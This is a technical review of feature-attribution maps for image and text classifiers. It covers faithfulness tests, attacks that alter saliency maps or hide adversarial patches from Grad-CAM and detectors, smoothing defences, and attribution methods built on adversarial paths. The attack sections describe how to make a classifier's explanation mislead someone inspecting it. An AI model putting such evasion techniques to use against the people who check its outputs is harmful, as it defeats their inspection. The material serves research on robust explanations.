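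In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) put ten faithfulness measures into one notation and prove that a map would be best on all ten if the sum of its values ranked every set of features by the effect of removing that set. An attacked image may have no such map. Suppose removing pixel A, pixel B or both breaks the perturbation and lowers the goose score by 4, while removing pixel C or D alone lowers it by 2.5 and removing both lowers it by 5. The map must give A and B each a higher value than C or D, so the sum for A and B is higher than the sum for C and D, even though removing A and B lowers the score less.

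For text classification, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the words or word pieces at a time and records how often the label flips rather than the probability. On an attacked text, this test would count a flip back to the original class the same as a flip to a third class, so it would also have to record the new label.

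*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the removal curves directly, by training a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that these curves establish that the highlighted pixels control the output, but not that the classifier uses the same internal computation for the edited image as for the original. For example, when the image has been attacked, a fall in the goose score looks the same on the curve whether the edit removed evidence for "goose" or broke the perturbation.

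### Tests in which the altered features are known

The most direct tests use alterations whose location the researchers know, such as adversarial patches, which are visible stickers in the image. Jha and colleagues added a patch that made Inception-v3 label 347 of 1,000 photos "banana". Blackening the 0.4% of pixels ranked highest in the map changed the label in 99.7% of these cases, and in their examples most of the blackened pixels were inside the patch. The patch covered about a quarter of the photo and should still work after a few random edits, so the map probably found the cause here. However, attackers can also make patches that maps don't highlight.

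In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) altered the features of malware until classifiers called it benign, and added random noise to the background of handwritten digits. They explained the wrong answers on malware with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and those on digits with SHAP. They then checked whether each altered feature counted for or against the original class.

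With two classes, suppose the attack alters ten features. Six count towards "benign", three count towards "malware" and one counts towards neither. The precision of this example is 0.6 and its error is 0.3. Amich and Eshete call an example highly correlated if it fools the model and its precision is above 0.5. The table shows five of their eight classifiers:

| Classifier | Highly correlated examples | Altered features that support the original class |
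|---|---|---|
| Malware code, neural network | 96.7% | 4.9% |
| Malware code, boosted trees | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Malware behaviour, decision tree | 66.9% | 37.9% |
| Malware behaviour, random forest | 36.1% | 60.7% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 44.3% | 49.4% |

Over all eight, the averages were 55% and 36%. Amich and Eshete take this to mean that many of the attacks' changes were useless or counterproductive. This is plausible for the digits, since random noise should help and hurt about equally often, and 49.4% is nearly half. But unfaithful explanations could produce the same numbers, and we can't distinguish the two possibilities from the correlation alone.

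In a follow-up experiment, Amich and Eshete altered only features that the explanation of the clean input had counted in favour of the correct class. Accuracy under attack fell by a further 13 percentage points on average and reached zero on four of the five classifiers of malware behaviour, so the explanations contained information about the models. But for the random forest, LIME still counted 51% of the altered features in favour of "malware" after an attack that succeeded every time. Amich and Eshete attribute the remaining errors to the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP.

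Explanations may also show added evidence better than missing evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes 100 classifiers, each trained on photos of two similar species with randomly assigned labels. The researchers altered the photos with one label, for instance by adding a watermark, so that the alteration was the only useful clue. About 70% of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have relied on the alteration. The maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

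*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar gap for text. It applies SHAP to features found inside a model by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active parts. SHAP identified the features affected by an edit with an AUC of 0.79 when the edit inserted sentiment into a text, but 0.51 to 0.52, close to chance, when it deleted sentiment. A separate readout still registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. The paper suggests that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

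An untargeted attack can add evidence for "goose" and remove evidence for "dog" at the same time. Neither study tested attacks, but if the gap also holds for attacked photos, a map would show the added goose evidence more reliably than the lost dog evidence. A dog map with no clear pattern would then be weak evidence that the attack had not changed the dog's pixels.

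## Attacks that control the explanation

An attacker who can calculate how a map depends on the pixels can control the map much as other attackers control the predicted class. Some attacks change the map but keep the prediction, which could direct a doctor to the wrong part of a scan. Others change the prediction but keep the map looking normal, so that someone who inspects the map doesn't notice the attack.

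### Same prediction, different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, look for the small perturbation that changes the map most without changing the predicted class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(R(x),\,R(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the map for the predicted class's logit, with its absolute values rescaled to sum to 1, and $D$ measures the difference between two maps. $D$ has three versions. One is used to lower the map's values at the pixels that ranked highest on the clean image, one to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and one to concentrate the map in a region that the attacker chooses.

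This objective constrains only which class scores highest. In the running example, the logits 5, 3 and 1 for dog, cat and horse could become 5, 4.9 and 1. The prediction would still be "dog", but its probability would fall from 87% to 52%. In the experiments, however, the confidence in the predicted class didn't change significantly.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the explanations of a small network, SqueezeNet, on 512 ImageNet photos. In a photo of a trailer truck, they shifted the focus of the saliency map from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still predicted "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate than gradient maps or DeepLIFT.

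Random noise that changed every pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255 left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps barely changed, so this measure exaggerates how different two maps look. The shift in the maps' centre of mass matched the visible change better, and by that measure the optimised attacks had a much larger effect than noise.

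The attack in Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, is stricter about the scores. It minimises

$$\|R(x+\delta)-m\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|_2^2$$

where $m$ is any map the attacker chooses, $p$ is the list of all class probabilities, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises changes in every class's probability. Moving the logits to 5, 4.9 and 1 would change $p$ by a length of about 0.5, while the median change in the experiments was on the order of 0.001.

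Dombrowski and colleagues altered 100 ImageNet photos for each of six attribution methods, so that the method's map explaining VGG-16's decision resembled the map for another, randomly selected photo. For example, a photo of a dog got the map of a cat photo. In another example, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". The altered photos looked almost the same as the originals, and no prediction changed. Three other networks gave comparable results.

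So the explanation map can change almost arbitrarily even if all the class scores stay nearly the same. This is compatible with completeness, which fixes only the sum of a map's values. Because the scores barely change, a detector can't find this kind of attack from the image's class scores alone.

### Kinks and curvature

Most of the networks in these experiments use the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, which makes each logit piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between two pieces. A logit with two pixels is enough to show the effect:

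$$z = \max(x_1,x_2) = x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$$

The gradient map is (1, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). The logit is 1.01 at both inputs. Changing each pixel by 0.01 moves the entire map from one pixel to the other.

An attacker can't find these jumps by following gradients, because the second derivative of a piecewise linear function is zero wherever it exists. Both groups therefore replace ReLU with a smooth function, softplus, during the search and then test the result on the original network:

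$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta t}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. In the two-pixel example, it gives these gradient maps:

| Function | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this for softplus networks. All images with the same score for the predicted class form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. If $n(x)$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby images $x$ and $x'$ on the surface,

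$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|_2\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(x,x')$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum. On a strongly curved surface, the path between two images can be much longer than the straight line, so images that look alike can still have very different maps. The right-hand bound also grows with $\beta$, so it sets no limit for a ReLU network, where $\beta$ is effectively infinite.

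The attacks become weaker when $\beta$ is smaller. This is better evidence that curvature makes them work than the upper bound, which can't prove it. The theorem covers only gradient maps, although the attacks also work on other explanation methods.

Ghorbani and colleagues give a related explanation. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. They illustrate this with a score of the form $g(w^\top x)$, for which the gradient at every pixel changes by the relative amount

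$$\frac{(w^\top\delta)\,g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

This can become large when there are many pixels. But the amount is the same for every pixel, so a map rescaled to sum to 1, like the ones they attack, would not change. The example shows how a map's size can change, but changing its pattern takes a more complicated network. In such networks, they report, the direction that changes the map most can be at right angles to the direction that changes the prediction most. This would help explain why an attacker can change one without changing the other.

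They also caution that a map that is easy to manipulate isn't necessarily wrong. In the two-pixel example, each map correctly shows which pixel affects the logit at its input. The maps are unstable because the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs, so this kind of attack shows that the maps are unstable but doesn't by itself show that they are unfaithful.

### Smoothing and its cost

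Dombrowski and colleagues propose calculating the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with $\beta$ around 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps for manipulated photos returned to the originals for all six explanation methods.

SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, had much the same effect. For a one-layer network, the softplus copy's gradient provably equals SmoothGrad's average over infinitely many noisy copies, if the noise has a particular distribution. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus copy needs one forward and one backward pass.

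Smoothing also made attacks harder when the attacker knew about it. The attacked maps resembled the attacker's chosen maps less, and the perturbations were about as visible as before or slightly more visible.

However, a smoothed map is the gradient of a different function, not of the original network. At the input (3, 1) in the two-pixel example, the ReLU map is (1, 0), but the softplus map with $\beta=1$ is (0.88, 0.12). The second pixel gets a nonzero score even though small changes to it have no effect on the original logit. The smoothed map could still be more useful, since it also reflects how the logit behaves a little farther from the input.

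Dombrowski and colleagues also observe that with a small $\beta$, gradient maps look more like the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation often gives similar maps for different classes, so some of the extra stability may come from losing information about the class, and the tests of robustness can't rule this out.

### An attack without the weights

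The attacks so far need the network's weights. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, use only the network's predictions and maps. Their attack starts from the class with the second-highest score. If the photo shows a dog and the runner-up is "cat", the attacker takes the photo that the network most confidently classifies as a cat, calculates its map, and selects the colour values with the highest positive attributions. The attacker then blends those values into the dog photo at the same positions:

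$$\hat x_i=(1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha\,\bar x_i$$

where $\bar x$ is the cat photo and $\alpha$ sets the strength. There is no search or repeated step.

Pesce and colleagues compared this with random noise on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The table shows how much the map changed, as a percentage of the original map's total, for $\alpha=0.03$ and DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines:

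| Share of positive values blended in | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | Transformer, attack | Transformer, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 105.8% | 52.1% |

In these tests, the average confidence in the predicted class changed by less than 2 percentage points. On the transformer, the attack was about twice as effective as noise at changing the maps. On ResNet-18, noise changed the maps more when the attacker blended in only a few values, and the attack had a modest advantage when the attacker blended in more. Pesce and colleagues say their method significantly outperforms noise, which is true for the transformer but overstates the ResNet-18 results.

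The percentages don't prove that the maps highlighted different objects. Doubling every value in a map would count as a 100% change, even though the pattern would stay the same.

The runner-up class was a sensible choice, because on CIFAR-10 photos from that class changed the maps at least as much as photos from the other classes did on average. But blending in evidence for "cat" probably also raises the cat score, and we can infer little about the other classes' scores from a small change in the confidence for "dog". Unlike the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, this one has no term to keep those scores from changing.

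### New prediction, same map

An attacker who changes the prediction may want the map to look as it did before. The attack in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, minimises the sum of two losses within a max-norm limit:

$$-\log p_t(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\|R(x+\delta)-m\|_2^2$$

The first term promotes a wrong class $t$ that the attacker has chosen, and the second keeps the map close to $m$, usually the clean image's map. (This is a different group from Zhang, Benz and colleagues, who measured the sums of logits.)

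The attack was tested on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photos for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and the attribution method, and the target classes were randomly chosen wrong ones. The success rate was 100% for gradient maps, for CAM, and for a method that trains a second network to draw the maps, and 96% to 98% for a method that searches for the best mask for each image. Average confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.98. Ordinary PGD succeeded every time, so adding the map to the objective had little effect on the success rate.

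Zhang and colleagues compared two maps by marking the positions above a threshold in each, then dividing the number marked in both by the number marked in either. On ResNet-50, the mask method's average overlap with the clean map was 0.21 after PGD and 0.65 after their attack. For the trained map network, it was 0.29 after PGD and 0.93 after their attack. Gradient maps showed the smallest improvement over PGD. On photos of skin lesions, the overlap was above 0.62 for all four methods.

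Feature squeezing, a detector that ignores the maps, could still catch these images. It simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the prediction changes. Smoothing caught about 99% of the attacked images for the mask method and the trained map network. When Zhang and colleagues included the detector in the attack's objective, the detection rates fell to 16.5% and 3.4%, respectively, and the maps stayed about as similar to the clean ones as before.

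These attacks are less surprising given that they compare the clean map for "dog" with the attacked map for "cat". In the running example, the maps total 5 and 6, so completeness requires a total absolute change of only 1. If the attacker stopped when the cat logit reached 5, completeness would require no change.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the map only partly describes the classifier's behaviour, so an attacker can control the two separately. They may be right, but an unchanged map doesn't prove it, since the attack may have acted through the dog's own pixels. Showing that a map is wrong requires knowing which pixels caused the decision.

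### Patches that Grad-CAM doesn't show

When an attacker uses a visible patch, we largely know which pixels changed the prediction, because the attacker changes nothing outside the patch. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) placed patches of 64 by 64 pixels in the corner of photos of 224 by 224 pixels. They optimised each patch to change the prediction and to keep the Grad-CAM map for the new class low inside the patch.

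For an untargeted attack, the objective is

$$\max\!\big(0,\;M+\log p_y\big)+\lambda\sum_{i\in\text{patch}} \hat R_i^{\,a}$$

where $y$ is the original class, $a$ is whichever class currently has the highest score, and $\hat R^a$ is its Grad-CAM map, rescaled to sum to 1. $M$ is about 6.9 for ImageNet, so the first term stops pushing once the probability of $y$ falls to 1 in 1,000. The explained class can change during the attack as different classes take the lead.

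Subramanya and colleagues tested this on VGG19 with 50,000 ImageNet photos. The patch covers about 8.2% of the photo, so a completely even map would have 8.2% of its total there:

| Attack | Success rate | Share of the map inside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ordinary patch | 99.94% | 50.9% |
| Untargeted, hidden patch | 99.95% | 2.6% |
| Targeted, ordinary patch | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| Targeted, hidden patch | 77.9% | 6.8% |

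Hiding the patch made the targeted attack less successful, but not the untargeted one. A likely reason is that an untargeted attacker can use whichever wrong class makes the patch easiest to hide, such as one for which the photo already contains some evidence. This could also explain why Grad-CAM places less of its map inside an ordinary untargeted patch than inside a targeted one.

The method also worked on GAIN, a network trained with extra supervision to produce better maps. The hidden patch accounted for 3.2% of the map there, compared with 37.9% for the ordinary patch, and the success rate was about the same.

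They then checked the GAIN patches with a different method, which slides a small black square over the image and records how far the score falls. The share of the map inside the patch dropped from 80% to 32%, although they had optimised the patches only against Grad-CAM. That is still almost four times the share in an even map, though they describe the patch as hidden here too. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that their attacks rarely transfer between different types of attribution method, and suggest using several methods together as a defence. An attacker who knows which methods the defender uses could presumably include all of them in the objective.

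Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably show the cause of a prediction. The experiment supports this if "cause" means the pixels that changed the prediction. But the patch can affect cells of Grad-CAM's coarse grid that are far from it. The map might correctly show which cells raise the new class's score and become misleading only when someone enlarges it and lays it over the photo. Either way, the overlay misleads a person trying to find the patch.

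### Checking the maps of two classes

Boopathy and colleagues reply that attacks on predictions look easy to hide because the checks use only one class's map. To test their lower bound for two classes in practice, they searched for successful attacks that minimised the change in the maps for the original class alone, for the original and new classes, or for all classes.

In the first example, the attack made the network classify a photo of a monkey as a fish. With larger perturbations, the attacker could reduce the change in the original class's map or in the average over all classes, but the change averaged over "monkey" and "fish" stayed high. When the attacker preserved only the "monkey" map, the "fish" map changed even more than after ordinary PGD.

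The averages over test images show the same pattern, but less strongly. The table gives the smallest change that the attacker achieved in the CAM maps, measured as the total absolute change per class divided by the range of values in the clean map. The values aren't comparable between datasets, because the maps have different sizes.

| Dataset | Original class only | Original and new class | All classes |
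|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.07 | 3.27 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.95 | 2.50 | 1.79 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 49.3 | 62.0 | 49.9 |

The change for the original class alone was only 6% to 22% lower than the change for both classes. Raising the perturbation limit by 60% changed the two-class figures by at most about 3% and the original-class figures by at most about 9%. So the two-class check was harder to evade, but the one-class check was also hard to evade on average.

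With Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the second class made almost no difference, with averages of 4.95 for one class and 4.98 for two. This may mean that Integrated Gradients is hard to manipulate, as Ghorbani and colleagues also found. Or the attacker's search may have worked poorly, because calculating how these maps change involves the same second derivatives that cause problems in ReLU networks.

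These results are consistent with the successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues compare the clean map for one class with the attacked map for another, and the two-class bound doesn't apply to that comparison. Subramanya and colleagues require only that the map be low inside the patch, so the change can appear elsewhere in the image.

An attack may preserve one class's map without being designed to. In a separate test by Subramanya and colleagues, ordinary PGD changed the prediction, but the Grad-CAM map for the original class still had an overlap of 0.77 with its clean version, where 1 means identical. The map also located the object almost as well as before, with an error rate of 67.7% compared with 66.7%.

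Boopathy and colleagues used only targeted attacks. An untargeted attack might be easier to hide, because the attacker could accept the runner-up class, for which the lower bound is smallest.

### The same check without the clean image

Someone who receives only the attacked image can't run the two-class check. The check requires the clean maps for both the originally predicted class and the new class, and the attacked image reveals only the new class.

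In the running example, the attacked image's dog map totals 2 and its cat map totals 6. A genuine photo of a cat could have the same totals. The bound limits how similar the maps of two images can be, so no single image can violate it.

The user might be able to guess the original class, because for some attacks the noise test by Roth and colleagues often identifies it from how the scores change. The user could also try to remove the perturbation and use the result in place of the clean image, but removing it could change the maps too. The user would then need a threshold for how much change is normal, and an attacker who knew the procedure could try to stay below it.

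A user who has the clean image can detect the attack without the maps by classifying both images and checking whether the answers differ. Comparing the maps would then help only to show where the evidence changed.

The two-class measure is more useful during training, when the developer has each clean image and can generate an attacked version. Boopathy and colleagues use it then to make networks more robust. Because the developer may not know the new class in advance, they include every other class's map and weight its change by that class's probability on the attacked image. In the running example, the change in the cat map would have a weight of 0.97 and the change in the horse map 0.01.

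## Attribution methods that use attacks to explore the other classes

Some attribution methods attack the classifier to find out which pixels keep the original class ahead. They address a weakness of Integrated Gradients, which is that its results depend on a chosen baseline image. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i - b_i$, the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline's, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets a value of zero, however much the classifier relies on it. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) show that a dog gets more of the attribution when the baseline's colour is the opposite of the dog's, and the background gets more when the two colours match. In one photo of a white dog and a black dog, this makes it unclear which dog the network used to recognise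 a Labrador.

An adversarial example is a less arbitrary baseline because, as *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) points out, the model itself determines it. Each pixel's attribution is the integral of its gradient along any path from the adversarial example to the original image. As in Integrated Gradients, the attributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores. The two images look nearly the same but get different labels, so the attribution map shows which small differences separate the two classes. Someone still has to choose the attack and the wrong class, and the methods below differ mainly in that choice.

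### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, build one path for each of several wrong classes:

1. Pick a wrong class $k$ at random.
2. Compute the gradients of $p_k$ and $p_y$ at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $p_k$, and call the change $d$.
4. Add $-d_i\,\partial p_y/\partial x_i$ to the map at each pixel $i$. To first order, this is how much the change in that pixel lowered the original class's probability.
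5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model predicts $k$ or the path reaches its maximum length, for example 20 steps.

The final map is the sum over 20 wrong classes, which can take 800 gradient computations for one image.

Pan and colleagues justify the sum with the fact that all probabilities add up to 1, so that

$$\nabla_x p_y = -\sum_{k\neq y}\nabla_x p_k$$

They conclude that classifying a photo as a dog amounts to distinguishing the dog class from every other class. The equation holds at each image, but the paths lead to different images. They therefore assume, as they acknowledge, that the summed maps are equivalent to an ordinary attribution for "dog".

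Adding the maps can also remove information. Take the earlier linear classifier in which each logit equals one pixel, with the input (5, 3, 1). Per unit of $\epsilon$, the first step of each path contributes:

| Path towards | Dog pixel | Cat pixel | Horse pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.115 | 0.102 | −0.014 |
| Horse | 0.115 | −0.102 | 0.014 |
| Sum | 0.231 | 0 | 0 |

The cat path gives the cat pixel a positive attribution, because the pixel's low value helps keep the classifier from choosing "cat". The horse path lowers the same pixel, and the two contributions cancel. The cancellation is exact only because there are two wrong classes, but a sum over many classes can also hide what separates the original class from one close competitor.

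The map for a single wrong class keeps that information. For a photo of a koala, the map against "toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal, while the map against "polecat" also highlighted the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk helps because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. This is one photo and their reason is a guess, but the two maps show that the explanation of a "koala" decision can depend on which class it is compared with.

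Random sampling usually misses the runner-up class, since twenty classes drawn from ImageNet's 999 wrong ones include it only 2% of the time. But Pan and colleagues argue that different classes share much of the relevant information, and their scores partly support this. On 1,000 ImageNet photos and Inception-v3, the insertion score rose from 0.408 with one wrong class to 0.532 with ten and 0.561 with twenty, so the gains became smaller. Integrated Gradients scored 0.294, but the plain gradient map scored 0.537, so the method needed more than ten classes to beat it. The deletion score got slightly worse with more classes, going from 0.043 to 0.048, compared with 0.032 for Integrated Gradients.

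### The nearest boundary

Wang and colleagues propose Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which keeps the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients and uses the nearest adversarial example as the baseline. Finding the exact nearest one takes too much computation for a large network, so they run PGD, Croce and Hein's improved version of it, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and keep the closest example found. The attribution map therefore involves one wrong class, the class of that example.

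Their argument starts from a linear classifier with two classes, where the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary fully describes the decision. A deep network's boundary has many pieces around each image, and the gradient at the image may not be perpendicular to any of them. Averaging gradients along the path to the nearest boundary should capture more of the pieces that matter.

With more than two classes, however, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses only part of the boundary's direction. The boundary between dog and cat is where their logits are equal, so the direction perpendicular to it is $\nabla_x z_{\text{dog}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{cat}}$. The method integrates only the gradient of the dog logit. The cat logit affects where the path ends, but its gradient is not included in the map's values.

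Wang and colleagues tested their maps on 1,500 ImageNet photos with boxes drawn around the objects. On an ordinary ResNet-50, their method placed 54% of the attribution inside the box, compared with 50% for Integrated Gradients and 55% for SmoothGrad. The methods differed more in how much of the attribution inside the box was positive, which was 87% for theirs, 51% for Integrated Gradients and 58% for Adversarial Gradient Integration. They acknowledge that the boxes are imperfect and that a baseline on the decision boundary may simply filter out noise.

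The classifier labeled all the photos correctly. On an attacked photo, the nearest boundary might well be the one with the original class, and the map would then show what separates "goose" from "dog". Someone investigating the attack would find this contrast more useful than one with 20 random classes.

### Untargeted paths

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, let the attack choose the wrong class. Their method raises the loss $J$ of the original class step by step and stops as soon as the label changes. If $x^0, \dots, x^n$ are the images along the way, pixel $i$ gets

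$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac12\left(\frac{\partial J(x^k)}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial J(x^{k+1})}{\partial x_i}\right)\big(x_i^{k+1}-x_i^k\big)$$

Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order approximation of the loss. It is the trapezoidal rule applied to the path integral, and the values sum approximately to the rise in the loss. In the running example, the loss is 0.14 at the start and 0.72 where the scores for cat and dog are equal, so the map would total about 0.58.

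They use the softmax output because logits can be misleading on such a path. In their example, an attack changes the logits of classes A, B and C from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. Class C loses its lead to B even though its logit rises. A complete attribution map for C's logit would sum to −0.05, as if the original image contained less evidence for C than the attacked one. C's softmax probability falls from 35.6% to 33.8%, as expected.

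The path usually takes 3 to 10 steps, and the method uses each gradient for both the attack and the map. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it processed 51.6 images per second, compared with 6.8 for Integrated Gradients and 0.28 for Adversarial Gradient Integration. Its insertion score was higher than that of Adversarial Gradient Integration on Inception-v3 (0.541 against 0.463) but lower on ResNet-50 (0.324 against 0.370).

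In *AttEXplore*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a targeted path may cross the boundaries of several other classes before it reaches the chosen one, which adds irrelevant contributions to the map. They also worry that a boundary's shape may be peculiar to one trained network. Their path is untargeted, and each step uses 20 altered copies of the current image. To make a copy, they add noise, convert the image into spatial frequencies, multiply these by random factors and convert the result back. The average loss gradient over the copies gives both the direction of the step and the values for the map.

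The altered copies of the input stand in for slightly different networks. For a linear score $w^\top x$, setting a feature to zero has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so changing the input can imitate changing the model. In a deep network, the equivalence is exact only for the first layer's weights, but attackers use altered copies to make adversarial examples that other networks also misclassify. On Inception-v3, AttEXplore had an insertion score of 0.473 and a deletion score of 0.030, compared with 0.424 and 0.044 for Adversarial Gradient Integration.

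### Reading the perturbation itself

A simpler approach uses the locations where the attack changed the input, without a path integral. Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, run an untargeted PGD attack with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. They divide the image into segments of similar colour and keep only the most strongly changed pixels, those in the top and bottom 15% of signed changes. The explanation consists of the segments with the highest share of these pixels.

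Each PGD step in this method is proportional to the loss gradient, so the perturbation is an accumulated gradient map of the original class's probability, with the signs reversed. The segments make this map easier to read.

To justify the 15% threshold, Rahnama and Tseng restricted the attack to some of the pixels. ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet was 7% when the attack changed only the two tails and 88% when it changed only the middle 70%. The tails contain most of the perturbation's length, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would recognise those pixels as important features.

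Because the attack is untargeted, Rahnama and Tseng interpret the result as a contrast with neighbouring classes. Their clearest examples come from a network that recognises spoken words. For "three", the explanation highlighted the opening "thr", which distinguishes the word from its neighbour "tree". For "right", whose neighbour "five" has the same middle vowel, it highlighted the first and last sounds. A user who didn't know the neighbouring class would have trouble making sense of either explanation.

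### Local Attribution

Local Attribution combines untargeted and targeted steps but stays close to the input. Zhu and colleagues argue that long paths lead to images for which the model's gradients mean little. They count an image as out of distribution once the model's answer changes. They also argue that the importance of the remaining features is hard to judge after an attack has destroyed the main ones. For example, if the cat is gone from a photo, ranking the background pixels doesn't explain why the model classified the original photo as a cat.

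The method therefore confines every pixel to a small range around its original value:

$$|\tilde x_i - x_i| \le \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \frac{x_i}{s}$$

With $s = 20$, the setting in the main experiments, each pixel can change by up to 5% of its value. Averaging the change in the loss over this region would be useless, because to first order the increases and decreases cancel. Instead, the method takes a point $\tilde x$ in the inner half of the region and moves it to a new point $\hat x$ with one attack step. The untargeted step raises the loss of the original class $y$, and the targeted step lowers the loss of a wrong class $t$:

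$$\hat x = \tilde x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla J(\tilde x, y)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat x = \tilde x - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla J(\tilde x, t)\big)$$

The attribution of pixel $i$ is the average first-order change in the original class's loss that its movement causes:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat x_i - \tilde x_i)\,\frac{\partial J(\tilde x, y)}{\partial \tilde x_i}\right]$$

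The algorithm targets the wrong classes from most to least probable. For each one, it takes 20 steps on most networks. Each step starts from the clean image and uses the gradient at the previous point. With 20 wrong classes and one untargeted run, this makes about 420 steps per image.

The argument requires the model to keep its answer throughout the region, but the region's definition doesn't ensure this. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a white pixel can change by almost 13 levels, and attacks often succeed with smaller changes.

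The scaling by $x_i$ also brings back the problem with the black baseline. For an untargeted step, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{x_i}{2s}\left|\frac{\partial J(\tilde x, y)}{\partial \tilde x_i}\right|$$

If the range over which each pixel can change is scaled by its value, a black pixel stored as zero can't change, so its attribution is always zero. Zhu and colleagues found that this scaling gave better insertion and deletion scores than equal ranges for all pixels. This may be partly because of how the test works. If insertion starts from a black image, adding dark pixels barely changes it, so a map that ranks bright pixels first has an advantage.

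### The neglect argument

Zhu and colleagues include targeted steps because they think untargeted steps might neglect the other classes. The gradient of the original class's loss weights the logit gradient of another class $j$ by its predicted probability $p_j$, which is usually small. The gradient of the loss for a targeted attack on $j$ weights the same logit gradient by $1-p_j$ in magnitude, which is close to 1 when $p_j$ is small.

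This is true of most classes individually. If an ImageNet network gives the original class 90%, the other 999 classes share 10%, and their average weight is 0.0001. But together they have the same weight as the original class, 0.1, and an untargeted step concentrates that weight on the highest-scoring of them. That may suit an explanation of "dog", because if the score for "horse" was never close to the highest, the evidence against "horse" had little to do with the decision.

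The targeted steps also don't do quite what the argument promises. In the formula for $A_i$, the wrong class's loss determines only which way each pixel moves. The size of the contribution still comes from the gradient of the original class's loss, in which the wrong class has its old, small weight. For the linear classifier with the input (5, 3, 1), the contributions at the clean image are:

| Step | Dog pixel | Cat pixel | Horse pixel |
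|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.0167 | 0.0088 | 0.0004 |
| Targeted at cat | 0.0167 | 0.0088 | −0.0004 |
| Targeted at horse | 0.0167 | −0.0088 | 0.0004 |

The step aimed at "horse" gives the horse pixel 0.0004, the same as the untargeted step. The larger weight $1-p_j$ would appear in the map only if the method multiplied the step by the gradient of the wrong class's loss.

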